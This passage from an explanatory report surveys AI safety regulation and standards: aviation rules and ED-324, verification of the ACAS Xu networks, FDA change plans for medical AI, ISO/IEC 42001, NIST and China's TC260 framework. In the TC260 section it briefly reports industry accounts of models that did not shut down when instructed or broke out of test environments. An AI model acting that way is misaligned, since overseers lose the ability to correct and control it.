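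EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to make these connections. Comments on the first closed in March, but on 10 September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Until the rules are ready, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects.

EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge).

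### ED-324

EASA's proposal allows for an industry standard that gives detailed methods. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have been developing one together since 2019, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It covers equipment in crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and air traffic systems on the ground.

ED-324 applies to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers put this constituent through a W-shaped process and then apply the existing standards unchanged, using DO-178C for the software and DO-254 for the hardware.

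SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard, describes a first edition limited to models that learn from labelled examples before release, and to assurance level C or below. Developers cannot use this edition if the hazard assessment gives level A or B. The edition also leaves out cybersecurity and human factors.

This limit may not match EASA's. According to 120magl, the proposal allows assurance levels from AL2 down to AL6, while the committee equates AL3 with level C. If both use the same scale, there will be no standard for some systems that EASA would accept.

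Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

The FAA has tried this with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on a real product that uses a small neural network in place of a heavier algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to require without exposing flights to much risk. They agreed on a method of compliance within the existing rules, and the network received no concessions for being only one part of a larger program. This is encouraging for simple advisory tools, but level D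 covers only functions whose failure would have minor effects.

ED-324 is behind schedule. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. A companion report of worked examples has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. The delay to ED-324 also affects EASA, which had worried that the standard would not be ready in time to support its rules.

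### Proving what a network will do: ACAS Xu

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can show that a neural network behaves correctly across a large range of inputs. Formal verification can prove mathematically that at least some properties hold for every input in a stated range. Researchers have studied it most closely on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions.

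ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or not to turn. The original design looks up a score for each option in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Their prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks fit into 2.4 megabytes.

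This case is unusually favourable for learned software because the table gives the intended score at every point of its grid. The developers therefore have a nearly exact specification, which the Munich person detector lacks.

Each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If an engineer fixes which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that handles the two cases for a unit separately only when it has to. It searches for an input that violates a property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

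*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* credits Reluplex with proving ten properties of the early networks, but the results that Katz and colleagues published were more mixed:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "no turn" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In a similar situation, "no turn" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violations reported in 35 |
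| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "no turn" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If it is straight ahead and moving away, but slower, the advice is never "no turn" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties for particular encounters, such as turning sharply right if an aircraft is close and approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a sharp turn | 1 | No answer |
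| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a gentle left turn, the advice is to continue it or not to turn | 1 | Violation found |

One of these proofs took about two days. A year later, Shiqi Wang and colleagues reported that two of the violations were false positives caused by rounding errors in Reluplex. An authority that relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that the program that produced it is correct.

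The tools have since become much faster. By 2025, the best programs in VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, could settle all 186 of its ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes each. For the competition's image classifiers, some with millions of weights, the programs typically prove that small changes to a particular picture cannot change the answer. This is useful but much weaker than proving that a network finds every runway. The stronger proof isn't possible because nobody can write down which sets of pixels show a runway.

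Even a complete set of proofs about the ACAS Xu networks would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. Each proof concerns one piece of advice, but an encounter involves a series of them, and each changes where the aircraft will be when it receives the next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision. A manufacturer would also have to allow for sensor errors and the time an aircraft takes to turn.

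One remedy is to use the network only where it agrees with the table. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a design that keeps the parts of the table where the two disagree and adds a conventional check to choose between network and table. This is a form of run-time assurance, which has a separate aviation standard, ASTM F3269. The design takes more memory than the networks alone, but the manufacturer can reuse much of the safety argument for the original table.

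## Medical devices that change after approval: ISO 14971 and the FDA's change plans

Makers of medical devices, like aircraft manufacturers, may want to retrain a model after approval. In the United States, they can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes in advance. The FDA reviews a plan for the changes along with the device itself. It expects makers to assess the changes within their existing risk management process, for which the established standard is ISO 14971.

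### From a missed nodule to a harmed patient

ISO 14971 uses the engineering definition of risk and divides the path to harm into steps. Take software that marks nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on CT scans of the lungs. A radiologist reads each scan with the help of the marks. The maker would work through these steps:

1. State the intended use and the misuse that anyone could foresee. The radiologist should read the whole scan, but a busy one may look only at the marked places.
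2. Identify the hazards, such as a missing mark or a false one.
3. Identify the hazardous situations, in which somebody is exposed to a hazard. A missing mark becomes dangerous when the radiologist also overlooks the nodule and reports the scan as clear.
4. Estimate the risk. The probability of harm is the probability of the hazardous situation multiplied by the probability that it leads to harm.
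5. Compare the risk with criteria that the maker has set in advance, and reduce it where necessary.
6. Weigh the overall remaining risk against the medical benefit.
7. Review the work before release, then collect information from hospitals and revise the estimates.

Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 people a year, of whom 100 have a cancerous nodule, and the software misses eight. A radiologist who reads every scan carefully finds six of those eight, so two patients go home with a clear report. If the delay harms half of such patients, one person in 10,000 is harmed. If the radiologist looks only at the software's marks, all eight go home with a clear report and four are harmed, so this misuse quadruples the risk even though the software is the same.

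The maker reduces risk in the same order as a machine builder. It can first train the model on more nodules of the kind it misses, then make the software hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a reading, and finally describe the known weaknesses in the instructions.

Some risk remains. If radiologists working alone find 75 of the 100 cancers, careful use of the software raises that to 98. But if it also puts false marks on a tenth of the healthy patients, the radiologist has 990 false alarms to dismiss, and some of those patients will have unnecessary biopsies. Unlike IEC 61508, which limits failure rates, ISO 14971 sets no limit on either kind of error, so the maker has to justify the balance. Weighing risk against benefit is easier to defend here than for a driverless car, because the patient who bears the risk may also benefit, while a pedestrian put at risk by a driverless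 taxi gains little from the ride.

### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification that gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning without changing that standard's requirements. The final draft that ISO (2025) circulated for a vote follows the steps of ISO 14971 in order and covers risks from data management, training, testing, information security and unwanted bias. Its annexes, which take up more than half of the document, explain bias, give examples of hazards and discuss devices that act with some autonomy.

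The draft also advises makers to set acceptance criteria before they train the model. A team that waits until the end can choose a figure its model already reaches. The SMIRK team did something similar with one of its limits.

Estimating the probabilities in step 4 is harder for learned software because makers of AI devices often lack the experience with the technology that makers of other devices can draw on. *AI in imaging*, an article on regulation, quotes an earlier American guide, AAMI CR 34971, on this point. The guide also warns that an AI system can amplify errors and harm patients on a large scale.

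ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. ISO's summary of the 2025 draft did not mention this exclusion. The maker of a chatbot that advises patients can still follow ISO 14971, but has to work out the hazards of a conversation for itself.

### Approval in advance

Makers have good reason to retrain a nodule detector when hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients changes, or more labelled scans become available. But American regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A significant change normally requires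 a new application.

In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan as a way to avoid some of these applications. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, for devices with or without AI. The FDA issued its current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August of that year. A plan should include the same three parts as in the December 2024 edition, which describes them as follows.

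The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. The changes can improve accuracy, add new sources of the same kind of data, or adapt the device to a group of patients within the approved population. The maker also has to state how often it will update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

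The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the pass marks for the tests. If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the cause, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The protocol should also cover how the maker will inform users, monitor the device and, where applicable, return to the previous version.

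The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause harm in combination. For example, a new image filter might remove faint detail that a retrained detector has learned to use.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of what a plan can cover:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
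|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable, instead of detecting it |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on phones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a thermal camera, or by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
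| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

In the ventilator example, the plan lists the change, but the maker could not determine the correct answers by the method it had promised. Following the method therefore matters as much as making only the listed changes. A device that departs from its plan is generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application too.

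### Retraining the nodule detector

Suppose the FDA has authorised the nodule detector with a plan that allows retraining on new scans. The maker keeps 400 scans with confirmed nodules locked away from the people who train the model. It may release a new version if the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity, the share of nodules found, is at least 0.90. If the new version finds a share *p* of the 400, a simple formula gives the bound as

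*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/400).

| Nodules found | Sensitivity in the test | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 | 0.93 | 0.905 | Pass |
| 368 | 0.92 | 0.893 | Fail |

The failing version found more than 90% of the nodules, but 400 cases are too few to rule out luck. The smallest number that passes is 371, but under the Wilson formula, which is more accurate for proportions near 0 or 1, 371 fails and 372 only just passes, with a bound of 0.901. The plan should therefore name the formula so that the maker can't choose one after seeing the result.

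The plan also needs a limit on false marks, because a detector that marked everything would find all 400 nodules. It needs separate results for groups such as small nodules, because an average can hide poor performance on one group, as it did with the construction worker in SMIRK's tests.

### Using the same test again

A detector with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.90 has about a 3.6% chance of finding at least 371 of the 400 nodules. If the maker tries ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

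1 − (1 − 0.036)¹⁰ ≈ 0.31.

Results on the same scans are not fully independent, because successive versions tend to miss the same nodules. This lowers the figure, but if the 400 scans happen to be easier than average, every later version will also appear more accurate than it is.

The team also learns from the scores. Suppose several versions fail and somebody notices that most of the missed nodules lie close to the heart. The team adds similar scans to the training data, and the next version passes. It may be better at finding nodules near the heart, but its score now overstates how well it would do on 400 new patients. The training team can inflate the score this way without seeing the locked scans, by keeping the changes that raise it.

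New test cases for each version would solve both problems, but confirmed nodules are expensive to collect. A cheaper option is to limit the number of attempts and raise the pass mark. With ten independent attempts, a mark of 376 would keep the total chance of wrongly passing at about 3%, although a detector with a true sensitivity of 0.94 would then fail nearly half the time. The higher mark makes a lucky pass less likely, but it doesn't correct for what the team learns from earlier scores. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent this bias, but it does not prescribe a method.

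Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe a real update. Fibresolve, made by the company IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a new image model and takes account of age, sex and lung capacity. The team, which includes people from the company, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

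| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan allowed the new version to be up to ten percentage points worse on either measure. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed. The test supports the claim that the update did no serious damage, but three extra patients are too few to show an improvement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list the reuse of the patients as a limitation, though it also means that differences between patients cannot explain a difference between the versions.

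Losses within a ten-point margin could also add up over several updates. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, three updates could each lose nine points and still pass. The FDA therefore asks for a comparison with the original device as well as the latest version. Similarly, competitors who use the device as their reference for a 510(k) application have to compare their product with the version that the FDA reviewed, unless a later application has covered the updates.

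### How many devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan. The team call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and could not identify what keeps makers from obtaining plans. Inexperience does not seem to be the reason, since companies with differing levels of experience obtained them.

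Use of these plans is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or stated how far performance could drift before the maker had to retrain. The plans themselves may contain this information, since makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, but a hospital choosing a detector has no way to check.

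### Recalls and weak evidence

Monitoring is important because some AI devices are recalled after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) studied 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function.

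A recall may only require the maker to correct the software, while the device stays on the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found few formal withdrawals. It also found that missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls. But if a maker has not tested a device on patients like those in ordinary hospitals, the hospitals could plausibly be the first to discover the errors.

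Such gaps are common. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, makers had reported clinical performance studies for only half of the devices at the time of approval, and said they had done none for a quarter. Most of the studies used existing records, and only 2% were randomised trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* adds that the 510(k) route can pass a gap in the evidence from one device to the next, because each maker only has to show equivalence to an earlier product.

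This limits what a change plan can achieve. If the original test set contained few small nodules, a plan that requires each new version to match the original will preserve that weakness through every update.

### Who checks the updates?

The FDA approves the method and the acceptance criteria, but it does not review the result of each retraining before release. The maker documents the change in its own quality system. If it later submits a new application, FDA reviewers will want to know how the device now performs but do not intend to reassess changes that followed the plan. Unless an inspector checks the records, only the maker knows how many versions failed before one passed.

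The FDA restricts what a plan can contain. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, FDA staff stressed that plans are optional, that changes must keep the device within its intended use, and that manufacturers should consider setting boundaries for automatic updates. The agency has to find the device safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to an existing one, with every planned change included. If the agency is not satisfied with the plan, it can authorise the device without the plan.

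This is a good answer for a change such as supporting another phone camera, where a reviewer can judge the test in advance. It is less convincing for a detector that its maker retrains every few months, because the value of each test depends on how often the maker has already used the test data. Requiring makers to report the number of attempts and the age of the test set would help, and would take them very little effort.

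Tests before release also cannot show how a device performs years later. A hospital notices false marks at once, but it may discover a missed nodule only when the patient returns with symptoms. In the hospital with 100 cancers a year, if sensitivity fell from 93% to 85%, the software would fail to mark eight more cancers, spread over 10,000 scans. Somebody has to compare the software's output with later diagnoses to notice that. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and Congress has since told it to report whether it needs new powers to oversee such monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service.

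The European AI Act also lets providers define future changes during the first conformity assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

Generative AI is harder to fit into a change plan because it can give different answers to the same question even without retraining. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In August it published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. According to *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance* (Goryachev, 2026), the FDA acknowledges in the discussion paper that change plans assume a model whose behaviour is fixed at clearance. The comment period closed on 19 October.

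## Standards for organisations: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

When the FDA lets a maker release a retrained model without a new review, it relies on the maker's own procedures to stop a bad version. A management system standard sets requirements for such procedures. ISO and IEC published the first one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an overview from the Estonian standards body EVS, the standard applies to organisations of any size that develop AI, build it into products, use it to make decisions or manage systems that others supply. NIST in the United States and TC260 in China have written frameworks on the same subject that give guidance instead of requirements.

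### What a company has to do

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, its counterpart for information security. A company that already works to one of these can reuse many of its procedures. Suppose the maker of a camera like the one in Munich wants a certificate. It has to take these steps:

1. Define the scope. The company decides which sites, activities and AI systems the management system covers. It could include the camera and leave out the software that sorts its job applications.
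2. Adopt a policy. Senior managers approve the company's aims for AI, provide the money and staff, and make named people responsible.
3. Assess the risks. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates how likely each risk is and how serious the consequences would be.
4. Assess the impact on people. It considers what the camera could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. The detector may miss a worker, but the camera also films everyone in the hall all day, and a manager might use the recordings to time people's breaks.
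5. Choose controls. Annex A lists 38 of them, such as recording where training data came from and giving users a way to report problems. The company may use others, but has to compare its choice with the annex and explain in writing why it has included or left out each control.
6. Audit itself. People who did not do the work check at planned intervals whether colleagues follow the procedures, and senior managers review the results.
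7. Correct what is wrong. The company deals with the consequences of a failure, looks for the cause, checks for similar cases and finds out whether the remedy worked.

If a customer reports that the camera missed a crouching worker, the company could add a few hundred pictures of crouching people and retrain the detector. If the camera missed the worker because nobody had checked the training images for unusual postures, the company also has to change how it collects data, or the next model may miss people on ladders. An auditor can ask for the complaint, the analysis, the new procedure and proof that someone has followed it, but does not test the camera.

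ISO/IEC 42001 also sets no maximum miss rate. It would not prevent the company from deciding that missing one worker in ten was acceptable, although the machinery standards or a customer might.

The standard uses the broad ISO 31000 definition of risk, so the third step can cover lost sales as well as injuries. The impact assessment requires the company to consider the people its product might harm. The company must take the results into account when it assesses risk, but it decides how much weight to give them. The AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, which is one reason the EU asked for a different quality management standard, EN 18286.

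Several other documents support ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general guidance of ISO 31000 to AI and helps with the third step. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on the fourth, including when to carry out an impact assessment and what to record. ISO/IEC 42006 includes requirements for what certifiers' auditors must know about AI. The draft ISO/IEC 42007 covers schemes for assessing AI systems. OIML has encouraged its member states to comment on it because such schemes could apply to measuring instruments that contain AI.

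### The NIST framework

Congress told NIST in 2020 to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and responsibilities, and build a culture in which people report problems. This applies to everything the organisation does with AI.
- Map: establish where and by whom a particular system will be used, and what could go wrong. For the camera, this includes finding out that workers in one customer's hall wear fire-protection suits.
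- Measure: test and monitor the system for the risks on the map, for instance by counting how often it misses people in those suits.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first and act on them, which can mean not selling the camera to that customer.

The *Govern* function resembles the policy and audit steps of ISO/IEC 42001, and the other functions resemble its assessments and controls. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial summary, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories under the four functions. The categories and subcategories describe results to aim for, and a company can choose the ones that suit it.

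NIST also describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. These characteristics can conflict. For example, more video of workers would probably improve the detector, but it would also reduce their privacy. NIST leaves the organisation to settle such conflicts and does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Like the engineering definition, NIST's definition of risk combines probability with consequences, but it includes good consequences as well as bad ones.

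A profile adapts the framework to one technology or industry. The generative AI profile, published in July 2024, names 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. The risks include help with making chemical or biological weapons, confident false statements by a model, leaks of personal data and infringement of intellectual property. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

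NIST is revising the main framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The order named only the main framework, but two risks in the generative AI profile, information integrity and environmental impacts, are close to those subjects.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence". By the end of September, NIST's general topic page on AI, first published in 2017, was also titled *Super intelligence*. The name probably does not restrict the new framework to systems more capable than people, since the framework it replaces covers AI of every kind. NIST's illustration for the draft shows the same four functions as before.

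### China's framework

China has revised its framework every year since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee released on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, sorts risks into three groups:

- Inherent risks come from the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Examples are false output and training data that an attacker has altered.
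- Application risks arise in use. An AI agent, which carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, may have more access to a computer system than it needs. A robot may injure somebody because it has misread its surroundings.
- Secondary risks affect society, the environment and ethics, and include the possibility that people lose control of AI.

The framework then proposes technical measures against each group of risks and management measures for developers, service providers, users and government. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that version 3.0 pays closer attention to agents because their actions have effects outside the computer. TC260 gives agents a separate appendix, and it mentions industry reports of models that did not shut down when instructed or broke out of test environments.

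Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves each company to devise its own scale of risk, TC260 provides principles for grading risk. The grade depends on how capable the system is and on where and how widely people use it, and the safety measures should match the grade. A chatbot with a hundred million users could therefore need stronger measures than the same chatbot in one office.

The document covers both robots that injure people and the danger that foreign export controls will cut off China's supply of chips. Injury is a risk of harm in the engineering sense, while losing the chip supply threatens the country's industrial aims and counts as a risk only under a definition like that of ISO 31000. The word *anquan* in the Chinese title can mean either safety or security, so it does not show which of the two a particular measure is about.

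The framework is not mandatory, but Wen expects it to be a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising products. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, acknowledges in the same report that China still lacks routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Third parties can verify little about these problems until such tests exist.

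Companies also helped write the guidance that applies to them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0, along with research laboratories and universities. The companies know the technology well, but they also have an interest in measures they can easily meet.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework 1.0 | China's framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Requirements for an organisation | Voluntary guidance | Guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark |
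| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty | Probability and consequences, good or bad | Broad, from injuries to interrupted chip supplies |
| Limit on risk | The organisation sets it | The organisation sets it | Measures should match the grade of risk |
| Who checks | Internal auditors, and a certifier if the organisation wants a certificate | Nobody has to | The company, third parties and regulators |

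### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it was one of the first leading AI developers to obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditing firm Schellman Compliance issued the certificate. Schellman had been accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body which assesses certifiers.

Auditors of management systems normally examine a company's documents first and then check whether its staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each of the next two. ISO/IEC 42006 was not published until July 2025, so when Schellman issued this certificate, the published rules for certifiers were not specific to AI.

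A customer reading any certificate should look first at its scope, because it could cover a finished chatbot but not the research team that trains the next model. In the announcement, Anthropic (2025) describes the scope of its certificate only as "our AI management system", without naming the models, products or teams covered, and refers readers to its online Trust Center for the certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, gives a date of 21 October 2025 but no scope. Salesforce, the business software company, names Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI as the products under its certificate.

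Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for finding, assessing and reducing risks. It lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the main elements. An auditor can confirm that a company has such procedures and uses them, but the standard lets the company decide which tests to run and what result is good enough.

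Suppose a developer allows its model to give one dangerous answer for every 1,000 requests for help with making a weapon, and the model just meets this limit. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and had a plan in case the model failed. If people make 200,000 such requests a year, the model will give about 200 dangerous answers, and the developer can keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An FDA reviewer assessing a change plan can reject a pass mark as too low, but ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor no figure to compare with the developer's limit.

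The certificate is therefore useful evidence about how Anthropic organises its work, but it does not measure how often Claude gives harmful answers, deceives its users or exceeds its instructions.

### Does certification reduce harm?

A good study of ISO/IEC 42001 would count the harmful incidents involving each company's AI before and after certification, and compare them with those involving the AI of similar companies without a certificate. The standard is only three years old, and no agency collects such counts for AI in general. Researchers could perhaps start with driverless cars or medical devices, for which American regulators already collect reports of crashes and malfunctions.

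The best available evidence comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was a management system standard for protecting workers, and ISO has since based ISO 45001 on it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures and did not set a maximum injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with individual workplaces' injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

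Research has found that certified workplaces were safer, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. This selection effect makes a simple comparison misleading. Suppose ordinary factories have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, while those about to seek certification have 4. Better equipment then reduces injuries everywhere by 10%, and certification reduces them by a further 20% where it applies. The ordinary factories now have 4.5 injuries per 100 workers, and the certified ones have 4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.88. Comparing only these two figures would suggest that certification reduced injuries by 36%, rather than 20%.

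To address this, Viswanathan and colleagues matched each certified workplace with others that had been similarly likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. They estimated that certification reduced total recorded injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

The method cannot remove all selection bias. If a factory hires a manager who cares about safety, and the manager repairs the machines and applies for the certificate, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of the repairs. Employers also report their own injury figures, and certification might change how carefully they do so. According to the certification company Bureau Veritas, an association of certifiers supplied data for the research. Certifiers benefit from a favourable result, but the injury figures came from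 a government agency, which limits how much the certifiers could have influenced the result.

The effect may also depend on location. At six companies in Iran, injury rates were no lower in certified years than in others, although 66 company-years of records may be too few to detect a reduction of a fifth. The American study deserves more weight because it is larger and less prone to selection bias. It gives good reason to believe that a management system can prevent injuries even though it prescribes only procedures.

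It is much harder to infer that ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar effect. A factory manager usually learns when a worker is injured, and may pay higher insurance premiums as a result. An AI developer may never hear about a person who followed bad medical advice from its chatbot, so its internal auditors may have no incident to investigate. The remedies are also less certain, and a procedure for assessing and reducing risks works only as well as the methods staff have for doing so. Engineers know how to put a guard on a saw, but nobody knows how to make a large language model refuse every dangerous request.

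### The charge of paperwork

Critics of management system standards argue that certification rewards a company for producing documents. The company chooses the scope and the criteria, then pays the auditor, who may lose a client by being strict. If customers ask only whether a supplier has a certificate, the cheapest way for the supplier to satisfy them is to write procedures that change its work as little as possible.

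Auditors also see only a sample of the work. Suppose staff skipped the impact assessment for 5% of the changes to a company's AI systems. An auditor who examines 20 changes at random will find no gap with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the problem persists through three yearly audits, the chance that all three miss it falls to about 5%. This works only if the auditor picks the sample, because a company that picks it could leave out the unassessed changes every time.

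Defenders can point to the fall in injuries under OHSAS 18001, which had the same weaknesses, since employers wrote their own procedures and hired their own certifiers. Records can also help after a product hurts someone, because an investigator can use the risk assessment to find out whether the company knew about the danger and who accepted it. Without records, everyone involved can more easily claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

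Selection is less of a problem for a buyer than for a researcher. If safer companies are more likely to hold certificates, a certificate helps a buyer find a safe supplier, even if certification did not make the company safer. Viswanathan and colleagues showed that companies with fewer workplace injuries were more likely to be certified. AI certificates might instead be more common among companies with large compliance departments, whose models may be no safer than anyone else's.

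The charge is stronger against ISO/IEC 42001 than against OHSAS 18001, because nobody has compared ISO/IEC 42001 certificates with outcomes, as was done for OHSAS 18001. Companies could answer part of it with little effort by publishing the certificate's scope, the controls they left out and why, and the test results they regard as good enough to release a model. Spot checks by regulators, as in the Chinese scheme, would help with the auditor's conflict of interest, since a regulator does not depend on the company for its next contract.

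## The European AI Act and its harmonised standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and companies choose which of their AI systems it covers. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require anyone who sells a high-risk AI system in Europe to manage the risks it poses to people. The Act states this duty in general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that supply the detail. The first of these, EN 18286, took effect in October 2026.

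### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

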